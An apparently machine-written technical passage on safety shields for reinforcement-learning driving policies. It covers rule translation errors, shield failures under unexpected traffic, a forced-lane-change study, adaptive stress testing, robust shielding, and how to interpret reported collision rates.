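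Rules can also conflict. In one of SanDRA's test cases, the car approached a junction too fast to obey both the rule to keep a safe distance and the rule against braking abruptly. No proposed action satisfied both, so the checker rejected them all and the car braked to a stop.

Exceptions make traffic rules harder to check. The California Driver Handbook, the source of SafeAuto's rules, forbids crossing double yellow lines except to turn into a driveway or when signs direct traffic around a closed road. A checker must detect each exception, and if it misses the sign, it blocks the only lawful way past the closure. SafeAuto's translation prompt also leaves out permissions (anything a driver "may" do) and actions that are hard to measure, such as checking mirrors.

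Even a short formula can fail to enforce the traffic law it encodes. SafeAuto's stop-sign rule requires the car to stop or decelerate. Allowing deceleration makes sense while the car is still approaching the line, but a car that slows down and rolls past the sign never violates the rule. SafeAuto's heavily weighted red-light formula forbids accelerating, overtaking on the left and yielding, but on its own it allows the car to continue through the light at constant speed.

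SafeAuto uses a language model to translate the handbook, which can introduce further errors. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested models on general software requirements and found that they often reversed an "if-then" statement or left out one of the parties it applied to. Such a reversal would turn "if the light is red, the car stops" into "if the car stops, the light is red". A checker using that formula would allow the car to run a red light and would flag a violation when it stopped at a green light for a pedestrian.

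*LTLGuard* (2026) shows that an ambiguous requirement can have several plausible translations that are not equivalent. For instance, "wait until the road is clear" may or may not imply that the road must eventually become clear. Under the stricter reading, a car breaks the rule if it waits at a road that never clears.

A faulty formula in the checker can be hard to notice. The car may break the law even when the checker enforces the formula perfectly and a mathematical proof confirms that it does. Test results may not reveal the error either. The Highway Code study used the same encoded rules for training feedback and for measuring success, so an agent would have been trained on any mistranslated rule and then scored as compliant for following it. Finding such an error takes an independent test, such as having a person compare the checker's verdicts on recorded drives with the original law.

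## Failures when traffic departs from the shield's assumptions

A car can still crash even if its shield enforces a correct rule at every decision, because all the guarantees described so far depend on assumptions about where the car starts, how other road users move and how accurately the car carries out its manoeuvres.

### How a shielded car can still crash

- **The car starts in an unsafe state.** A driver hands over control at 30 m/s, 10 metres behind a car travelling at 25 m/s. If that car brakes hard, the ego vehicle hits it even if it brakes equally hard at the same moment.
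- **Another driver exceeds the assumed limits.** The ego vehicle enters a junction on green and needs 2 seconds to clear it. The shield assumes that drivers stop at red lights, but a car 25 metres away drives through at 15 m/s and arrives after 1.7 seconds.
- **The traffic model has the wrong probabilities.** In the model, one driver in 20,000 fails to give way, so a shield with λ = 0.9999 lets the car pull out. At this junction the true figure is one in 50.
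- **The car carries out the manoeuvre differently.** The shield has checked a stop from 30 m/s at 6 m/s², which takes 75 metres. On a wet road the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², and the car needs over 112 metres.
- **No action passes.** A lorry brakes ahead, another car follows closely and there is traffic alongside. The shield has to pick one of the actions it has just classified as unsafe.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes a lane-change collision between Google's self-driving car and a bus to an incorrect expectation of how the surrounding traffic would behave.

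After such a disturbance, the outcome depends on whether the car can still recover. Suppose a learned policy never brakes harder than 5 m/s², although the car can brake at 8 m/s². At 30 m/s, the car needs 90 metres to stop under this policy and 56 metres under full braking. If an obstacle appears 70 metres ahead, the car will hit it under the policy, but a controller that brakes fully would stop in time. If the obstacle appears 50 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the collision.

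In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) train a second network that corrects the policy's actions only when the policy alone would eventually crash and recovery is still possible. It switches off once the policy can avoid a crash on its own. In simulations of 1,708 urban scenarios, safety incidents fell by 48%. The guarantee covers only disturbances that leave the car in a recoverable state. In practice, neural networks estimate which states are recoverable, and their errors can make the correction start too late.

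### A highway shield tested with forced lane changes

Yan and colleagues tested a highway shield in ordinary traffic and then with neighbouring cars that forced their way into the ego vehicle's lane. They used the CARLA simulator and gave the software the true position and speed of every vehicle, so the tests did not include perception errors. The ego vehicle's top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s. At the study's maximum braking of 6 m/s², a car stops in about 8 metres from 10 m/s but needs 75 metres from 30 m/s, so the results provide little evidence about how the shield would perform at motorway speeds.

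The shield checks the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind in the present lane and in the adjacent lane. A lookup table with 16 rows gives the permitted actions, and the rows reduce to eight cases:

| Ahead in lane | Behind in lane | Adjacent lane | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Both safe | Faster, idle, slower, lane change |
| Safe | Safe | One or both unsafe | Faster, idle, slower |
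| Safe | Unsafe | Both safe | Faster, idle, lane change |
| Safe | Unsafe | One or both unsafe | Faster, idle |
| Unsafe | Safe | Both safe | Slower, lane change |
| Unsafe | Safe | One or both unsafe | Slower |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Both safe | Lane change |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | One or both unsafe | Idle |

The policy is a mixture of experts, in which a rule selects which of 11 networks makes each decision. One Q-network first chooses among all four actions. If the table forbids its choice, one of four networks chooses among the remaining three actions. If the table forbids that choice too, one of six networks chooses between the remaining two. If the third choice is also forbidden, the car takes the one action left.

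The reward comes from a reward machine, a small set of states with a reward rule for each. While the car's distances are safe, it gets more reward for driving faster; otherwise it gets none.

One baseline is the 2018 check by Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, which tries a single network's actions in order of Q-value until one passes. Another is expert takeover, in which the Intelligent Driver Model overrides unsafe behaviour. In the forced-lane-change tests, a car in the adjacent lane could cut in once the ego vehicle came within a randomly chosen distance. Aggressive drivers cut in with probability 1/9 and cautious drivers with probability 1/27, in both cases at most once per episode. Normal drivers never cut in. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision. The fourth column shows results for the 2018 check with a set of changes that Yan and colleagues call mapping.

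| Scenario | Mixture of experts | 2018 check | 2018 check with mapping | Expert takeover | Plain DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.1% | 8.6% |
| Merging | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48.2% | 97.3% |
| Exiting | 100% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 97.8% | 62.1% |
| Two lanes, forced changes | 92.9% | 38.0% | 87.5% | 78.1% | 5.0% |
| Merging, forced changes | 95.4% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.3% | 62.0% |
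| Exiting, forced changes | 92.7% | 66.6% | 85.8% | 75.1% | 27.5% |

In ordinary two-lane traffic, vehicles using either the new method or the 2018 check had no collisions. With forced lane changes, they crashed in 62% of episodes with the 2018 check and 7.1% with the new method. Another baseline, a DQN trained with a Lagrangian penalty, fell from 96.9% to 37.9%.

These rates understate the danger of a single cut-in. If the three driving styles are equally common, a driver who reaches the trigger distance has about a 5% chance of cutting in. Even with ten such drivers in an episode, there is a 60% chance that none of them cuts in. Yan and colleagues do not report how many forced lane changes occurred, so the crash rate per cut-in is unknown.

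A method could avoid collisions and still fail to complete the task. In ordinary traffic, the new method took the exit in 80.2% of episodes, compared with 42.3% for the 2018 check. Expert takeover avoided collisions in 97.8% of episodes but took the exit in only 0.1%, probably because its expert follows the car ahead and never changes lanes. Success rates were closer for merging, at 89.8% for the new method, 87.0% for the 2018 check and 89.3% for expert takeover.

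On a three-lane road, the new method had no collisions in ordinary traffic and averaged 7.34 m/s. With forced lane changes, it crashed in 13.4% of episodes and averaged 6.69 m/s. Its handling of the middle lane may contribute to the crashes. It treats the road as two overlapping two-lane problems, one with the left lane and one with the right, and follows whichever has the higher Q-value. If a car is cutting in from the right, the problem that includes the right lane should have a low Q-value, so the method may follow the other, which doesn't include that car.

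### What made the difference

Most of the improvement over the 2018 check seems to come from mapping. Adding mapping to the 2018 check raised its collision-free rate with forced lane changes from 38.0% to 87.5%. One mapping rule counts a vehicle as in both lanes once any of its corners is within half a metre of the line between them, so the shield can slow the car while the other vehicle is still crossing.

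Yan and colleagues also removed one component at a time from their own method in the same two-lane test:

| Version | Collision-free in training | Collision-free in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 92.9% |
| Without mapping | 0% | 37.7% |
| Without the mixture of experts | 74.3% | 38.8% |
| Without the reward machine | 98.3% | 87.1% |

The third row probably doesn't isolate the effect of having 11 networks. They exist to find an action that passes the check, so removing the mixture of experts apparently removes the check too. A fairer comparison is between the version without the reward machine, at 87.1%, and the 2018 check with mapping, at 87.5%. Both have mapping and an action check, but the first has 11 networks and the second has one. If their rewards were similar, the extra networks added nothing measurable here, and the reward machine added about 6 percentage points.

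### Figures that do not fit together

The full method had no collisions while training with forced lane changes but crashed in 7.1% of deployment episodes. Chance cannot explain the difference, because a 7.1% crash rate would have produced about 110 crashes during training, which lasted 500,000 steps, or at least 1,560 episodes of up to 320 steps.

The other methods' results also differ between training and deployment, in both directions. In the same test, the 2018 check was collision-free in 75.5% of training episodes and 38.0% in deployment, while expert takeover rose from 46.9% to 78.1%. The traffic may have differed between the two phases, or the training figure may cover only part of the training. The study also defines that figure in two ways, as the share of episodes without a collision and as the number of collisions. Its conclusion that the method stayed collision-free in both training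 and deployment holds only for ordinary traffic.

In merging, expert takeover was collision-free in 48.2% of ordinary episodes, but in 85.3% of episodes when neighbouring vehicles forced lane changes. This is also hard to explain, because the forced lane changes should have made the task harder.

The last row of the lookup table is a flaw in the design itself. The table forbids idling, which means keeping the present speed, when only the distance ahead is too short, yet requires it when the distance behind and the adjacent lane are unsafe too. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 4 metres behind a car travelling at 6 m/s, with another car close behind and traffic alongside. If it idles, it hits the car in front after one second. Braking at 6 m/s² would avoid this, closing the gap by only 1.3 metres, though the car behind might then hit the ego vehicle.

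When no action passes the shield's safety check, the car idles. Yan and colleagues give no argument that idling is safe, so it seems to be a default. RSS would require braking in this situation, because the driver behind is responsible for the gap between the two cars. A neighbouring car that forces its way in can make several distances unsafe at once, so some of the remaining crashes may come from this situation. The study does not report how often it occurred.

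### Searching for likely failures

The researchers picked the forced lane change by hand, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for hazards automatically. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes the method as a search for the most likely path to a failure and demonstrates it on an aircraft collision avoidance system. A reinforcement learner controls the environment instead of the vehicle and needs no access to the inner workings of the system under test. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the method to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing.

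Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, build on that scenario. At each step, the learner chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,D & \text{if time runs out without one} \\ -M & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

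where D is the distance between the car and the pedestrian, and M measures how unusual the chosen disturbance is. For a single quantity, M is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If a collision can result from one disturbance of 4 standard deviations or from three of 1 standard deviation, the penalties are 4 and 3, so the learner prefers the three small ones. The large penalty for running out of time makes almost any collision better than none.

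With this reward, the search mostly found crashes that the car could not have prevented, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a passing car. Corso and colleagues therefore added RSS to the reward, so that a collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the RSS rules for more than a set share of the time steps. In every crash found with the new reward, the car had broken the rules at some point, and in most it had done so for over a quarter of the drive. In one, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

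The search also tended to find the same failure repeatedly. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian coming too close to the car. Without using RSS, Corso and colleagues then rewarded the search for finding failures unlike those already found. Pedestrians caused 15 of the next 25 failures. In 4 others, a car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian, and in the remaining 6, one car followed another too closely.

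The car under test used the Intelligent Driver Model and had no shield. For a car with an RSS shield, the RSS reward could hide the most important failures. The shield should prevent most crashes in which the car breaks the rules, so the remaining crashes would be those that the search discards, such as a rear-end collision after the shield brakes hard. Lee's extension of the method looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Running it on the same policy with and without a shield could reveal crashes that the shield causes.

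Other methods train the surrounding cars directly. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this in a highway simulator, replacing rule-based drivers with ones that learn to cause failures. Finding no failures with either kind of search does not prove that a car is safe, because the search can use only the disturbances available in the simulator.

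### Allowing for errors in the traffic model

Robust shielding addresses wrong transition probabilities by using the worst-case values within ranges estimated from data. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic shield, which uses the best-case values, permits it.

The width of the ranges depends on the amount of data. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add and subtract a margin from each estimate:

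$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here N is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state, and δ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. Halving the margin takes four times as much data.

Suppose a shield allows an action only if the risk that the driver behind has to brake hard is at most 25%. In the data, the driver behind had to brake hard in 5% of cases when the ego vehicle kept its lane, 10% when it slowed down and 20% when it changed lanes to the left. The table gives the upper end of each range with δ = 0.05.

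| Observations per action | Keep lane | Slower | Lane left | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 40% | 50% | None |
| 100 | 19% | 24% | 34% | Keep lane, slower |
| 1,000 | 9% | 14% | 24% | All three |

All three actions are within the limit if the estimates are right, but the shield forbids the lane change with 100 observations and all three actions with 20.

Stricter thresholds need far more data. With λ = 0.9999, the margin in this formula exceeds the entire permitted risk until the action has been observed over 180 million times in that state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is much narrower for rare events and needs about 37,000 observations if no crash occurs. Both figures are for a single probability, and covering thousands at once takes more observations.

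In tests by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, robust shields kept to the required safety level but reduced reward somewhat. The reduction shrank as the data grew, and with up to 20,000 samples per action in each state, rewards approached those of a shield using the true probabilities.

Galesloot and colleagues compute the shield from a fixed set of recordings. They tested it on four benchmarks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of runs with the shield scored higher than the average run without it. On a small grid with holes in the ice, policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal, as a car would if it waited at a junction indefinitely to avoid a collision.

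Brorholt and colleagues update the ranges while the policy learns. At first, their robust shield usually found no action safe enough and fell back on a second rule, which permits the safest action and any others within 1 percentage point of it. In most tasks, the shield used this rule much less after one or two updates. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, however, it kept using the rule, and the trained policies were unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the 5% risk the shield was set to accept. The learner had found a mediocre route early and gathered most of its data there. This narrowed the ranges for that route, so the shield rated it safer than better routes with less data and kept the aircraft on it.

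To escape such traps, the learner ignores the shield in 5% of its decisions and picks at random from all actions. A car that decides once a second would ignore its shield about every 20 seconds, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

None of these three studies tested its shield on road traffic. Wider probability ranges cannot cover an event that is missing from the model. If the model has no transition for a car reversing on a motorway, the shield gives that event zero probability. Galesloot and colleagues and Brorholt and colleagues assume that engineers know every transition that can occur, as do Hamel-De le Court and colleagues in one version of their shield. The other version learns the possible transitions from data, but it assumes that each has at least a known minimum probability, so it can still miss a rarer event.

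## What a report of zero collisions proves

An event too rare to appear in a shield's traffic model will usually be missing from its test results too, because few tests are long enough to include one. A test without collisions therefore only puts an upper limit on the collision rate, and that limit depends on the number of independent episodes.

### The limit after n crash-free episodes

If each episode ends in a crash with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n episodes without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

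$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true crash rate were above the limit, a crash-free test would have had less than a 5% chance. The last column of the table shows how often a car making ten crossings a day would crash if its crash rate were at the limit.

| Crash-free episodes | 95% upper limit | One crash about every |
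|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | day |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 333 days |

The language-model driver SanDRA had no collisions in any of its sets of 30 highway runs with set-based prediction. Taken alone, each set is still compatible with a crash rate of almost one in ten runs. The Clopper–Pearson interval in the earlier examples is slightly wider, at about 3.7/n, because it splits the 5% error probability between its two ends.

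Confirming a strict threshold takes a very large test. A policy with a true success probability of 0.9999 has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 episodes without a crash, and one with twice that crash risk still has a 14% chance, so Bouton and colleagues could not confirm their threshold of 0.9999 with 10,000 crash-free crossings per scenario. Confirming it would take about 30,000 crossings without a crash, or about 47,000 with one crash. Their policy that chose randomly among permitted actions did complete 30,000 without a crash, but these were spread over three scenarios, so the result confirms the threshold only for the average of the three.

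### When episodes are not independent

The formula overstates the evidence if many episodes are nearly identical. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 runs, 50 from each of 20 recorded scenes. If the scene alone decides whether the car crashes, the test provides only as much evidence as 20 independent episodes, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 14%.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats the scene as the unit when computing a confidence interval for the collision-free rate. It draws 20 scenes at random from the 20 in the test set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the rate. The spread of the rates over 10,000 such draws gives the interval. This method, called the bootstrap, is useless for a test without collisions, because every draw is then also collision-free and the interval has zero width.

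The same algorithm can also produce better or worse drivers depending on the random seed used in training. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a CARLA study, tests each trained model for 60 episodes in each unfamiliar town but computes its confidence intervals across seeds, not episodes. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), an intersection study with five training runs per algorithm, one baseline had a left-turn collision rate of 17.4 ± 4.5%.

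Because of this variation, reporting only the best seed can give a collision rate of zero. Suppose five training runs each produce a policy that crashes in 1% of episodes, and each policy drives 100 test episodes. Each policy has a 37% chance of finishing its test without a crash, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 90%.

### One test, three collision rates

The definition of a collision rate can matter more than the number of episodes. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 intersection crossings, averaging 100 metres and 15 seconds each, the ego vehicle starts 50 crossings in a state that the shield already classifies as unsafe.

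| Outcome | Safe start | Unsafe start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 880 | 30 | 910 |
| Timed out | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Another car hit the ego vehicle from behind | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| The ego vehicle caused a collision | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All episodes | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Three conventions give three different results:

- **All collisions in all episodes:** 22 of 1,000, or 2.2%.
- **Only collisions that the ego vehicle caused:** 10 of 1,000, or 1.0%.
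- **The same, without the unsafe starts:** 0 of 950, or 0%.

The upper limit for the third result is 0.31%, well below both other rates. A confidence interval covers only chance variation under the chosen convention, so it doesn't show how much the convention itself changed the number.

Each convention can be reasonable for some purpose. Counting only the collisions the ego vehicle caused tests whether it met its own duties. A passenger cares more about the total, which includes any rear-end crashes that the shield's hard braking helped cause. Leaving out unsafe starts, as the urban study with recorded traffic did, is suitable for testing the proof but not for estimating the risk on real roads.

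Time-outs are easy to overlook. In the invented test, the car avoided a collision in 97.8% of episodes but reached its goal in only 91%. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* reports time-outs separately as a "frozen rate", the share of episodes in which the car neither crashes nor arrives within 25 seconds. In one of its comparisons, adding a learned check that corrects risky actions lowered the collision rate in left turns from 20.4% to 13.2% but raised the frozen rate from 0.4% to 2.6%. About a third of the apparent safety gain therefore came from cars that got stuck, although the collision rates varied by about 5 points between seeds.

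Another way to deal with time-outs is to count them in the score. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) gives a drive zero points if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, so a car that never moves scores zero.

A shorter episode leaves less time for a crash. If the risk per second is constant, a 6-second episode is about a fifth as likely to include a crash as a 30-second one. Even a collision rate of 0.1% per 6-second episode amounts to one crash every 100 minutes of driving, on average.

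Which scenes are tested also has a large effect. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a rule-based planner against Intelligent Driver Model traffic on two sets of 1,000 scenes from real driving logs. The planner scored 64 out of 100 on randomly chosen scenes and 24 on scenes chosen for heavy interaction.

In one study, PPO policies learned through self-play had an at-fault collision rate close to zero when the other cars used the same kind of policy. Against Intelligent Driver Model traffic, the rate was about ten times as high, and training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. These policies had no shield of the kind described here, but a shield computed from a traffic model can also perform better when the test traffic resembles that model. The forced lane changes on the simulated highway exposed a similar weakness in shielded policies.

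### From episodes to miles

Collision rates per episode are hard to compare with accident statistics, which are given per distance driven. If each crossing covers 100 metres, 10,000 crossings come to 1,000 km, or about 620 miles. If none of them ends in a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate is 3 per 620 miles, or about 4,800 per million miles.

*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic with perfect perception. The module had 4,160 crashes per million miles, about 2,000 times the average human driver's rate of 1.86. So 10,000 crash-free crossings would not rule out a crash rate per mile as high as Autoware's.

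The largest published record from real roads comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crash rates with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. The last column gives the number of 100-metre crossings a policy would have to complete without a crash of that type to show, with 95% confidence, that it beats the human rate.

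| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Crossings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 13 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 30 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 230 million |

Deaths are rarer still. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026 in its November 2026 release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, and 1.10 for all of 2025 in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Showing a rate below 1.02 would take about 294 million miles without a death, more than Waymo's total so far. *Certified Control* (2021) cites a similar figure of 275 million miles and adds that any change to the code invalidates the evidence. A developer who retrains the policy or adjusts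 the shield would, strictly speaking, have to start the mileage count again.

### Why the comparison is loose

A simulator usually counts any contact as a collision, while the human benchmarks count police-reported crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. Most contacts are far milder. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the crashes Waymo had to report changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph. Human drivers also don't report every crash. Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that are never reported to the police, but it makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

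The choice of outcome measure also affects comparisons on real roads. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers, the cars had an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury but a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes.

The miles also differ, because a simulated crossing consists entirely of conflict with other traffic, while an ordinary mile includes long stretches without any. Even for human drivers, the benchmark depends on location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the benchmarks by where in each city its cars drive, and it still does not call any comparison with human data perfect.

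Waymo's figures also show how many crashes a fault rule could leave out. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. There were 88 of these rear-end crashes, about half of Waymo's injury total. The published counts do not show which vehicle was in front, but a fault rule would remove every crash in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind.

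The road figures are for whole vehicles, including their sensors, brakes and software. A test that gives the shield exact positions covers only one part of such a system.

### Estimating rare crashes with fewer runs

Most simulated drives in ordinary traffic are uneventful and add little information. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the test and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of a particular drive x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) its probability in the more dangerous test traffic. The estimated crash rate after N drives is

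$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where I is 1 for a drive with a crash and 0 for any other.

Suppose a neighbouring driver cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000, and the ego vehicle crashes in one such case in 20. The true crash rate is then 5 per million drives, and ordinary simulation would need about 10 million drives to produce 50 crashes. If the test makes the driver cut in on one drive in 10, it produces about 50 crashes in 10,000 drives. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 10,000, which is again 5 per million.

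The method makes a test more informative only about the dangers that it makes more common. If all 10,000 drives in this test were crash-free, the upper limit for crashes after a cut-in would be about 0.3 per million drives. The upper limit for all other crashes would still be about 300 per million, because the test contained only 9,000 drives without a cut-in.

Cao and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often cars with their highway safeguards would crash in ordinary traffic. With the RSS safeguard, the car crashed 61 times in 7,193 km of aggressive traffic, in which drivers preferred time gaps of only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The weighted estimate for ordinary traffic was 8.0 crashes per million km. At that rate, it would take about 7.6 million km of ordinary driving to see 61 crashes, or 136,000 hours at the same average speed, compared with the 128 simulated hours the test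 took.

However, the weighted results may depend on a few crashes. The adaptive safeguard had only 11% fewer crashes than the RSS safeguard, but its weighted rate was 40% lower. The worst-case safeguard with lane changes had more crashes than either, yet its weighted rate was about half that of RSS. Its crashes may have happened in situations that are rarer on real roads, or one or two heavily weighted crashes may have dominated the RSS estimate. Intervals for the weighted rates would help distinguish these explanations, but Cao and colleagues give none.

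The test traffic must also include every way the car could crash. Importance sampling can fail otherwise, according to *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025). If the test never includes a driver who runs a red light, no weighting can account for the crashes such drivers would cause. The driving test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) partly guards against this. Its software picks out the vehicle most critical to the ego vehicle's safety and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The new probabilities are a weighted average of the ordinary ones and a set that favours dangerous manoeuvres, so every manoeuvre possible in the ordinary traffic model remains possible in the test.

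*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) lists several alternatives, including splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. Suppose one drive in 10 brings another car within 20 metres, one in 10 of those leads to a gap below 10 metres, and so on through five stages, ending in a collision. The collision probability is the product of the five probabilities, or 1 in 100,000. If the simulator restarts 1,000 drives from the states reached at each stage, 5,000 partial drives produce about 100 collisions. Without splitting, that would take 10 million complete drives. These collisions provide somewhat less information than 100 independent ones because the restarted drives share parts of their history.

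All these methods estimate the crash rate in a model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the true rate of crashes caused by cut-ins is ten times the estimate, even if the interval is narrow.

### What a report should state

The following details let a reader recalculate a collision rate under another convention and judge how far to trust it. The second column gives them for the invented test of 1,000 crossings, with made-up values where the earlier table has none.

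| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000 crossings from 200 scenes; results for all five training seeds |
| Exposure | 100 km and 4.2 hours |
| Collisions and interval | 22, or 2.2% (95% interval 1.4 to 3.3%, if episodes are independent) |
| Fault | The ego vehicle caused 10 of the 22 |
| Exclusions | None; 50 unsafe starts included, with 12 of the collisions |
| Goal-reaching rate | 91.0%, with 6.8% timed out |
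| Intervention rate | The shield changed 3% of decisions |
| Changed traffic | 41 collisions in 1,000 crossings when other drivers ignored priority |

The intervention rate helps a reader judge how much of the result is due to the shield and how much to the learned policy.

Published tests already include some of these items. Cao and colleagues give the number of runs, the distance, the hours, the interventions, and the crash rates in aggressive and ordinary traffic. Yan and colleagues report collisions separately from successful merges and exits. For real roads, researchers have agreed on a checklist of good practice called RAVE, which is becoming an international standard. It covers comparisons of crash rates between automated and human drivers, so a simulator study would have to adapt it.
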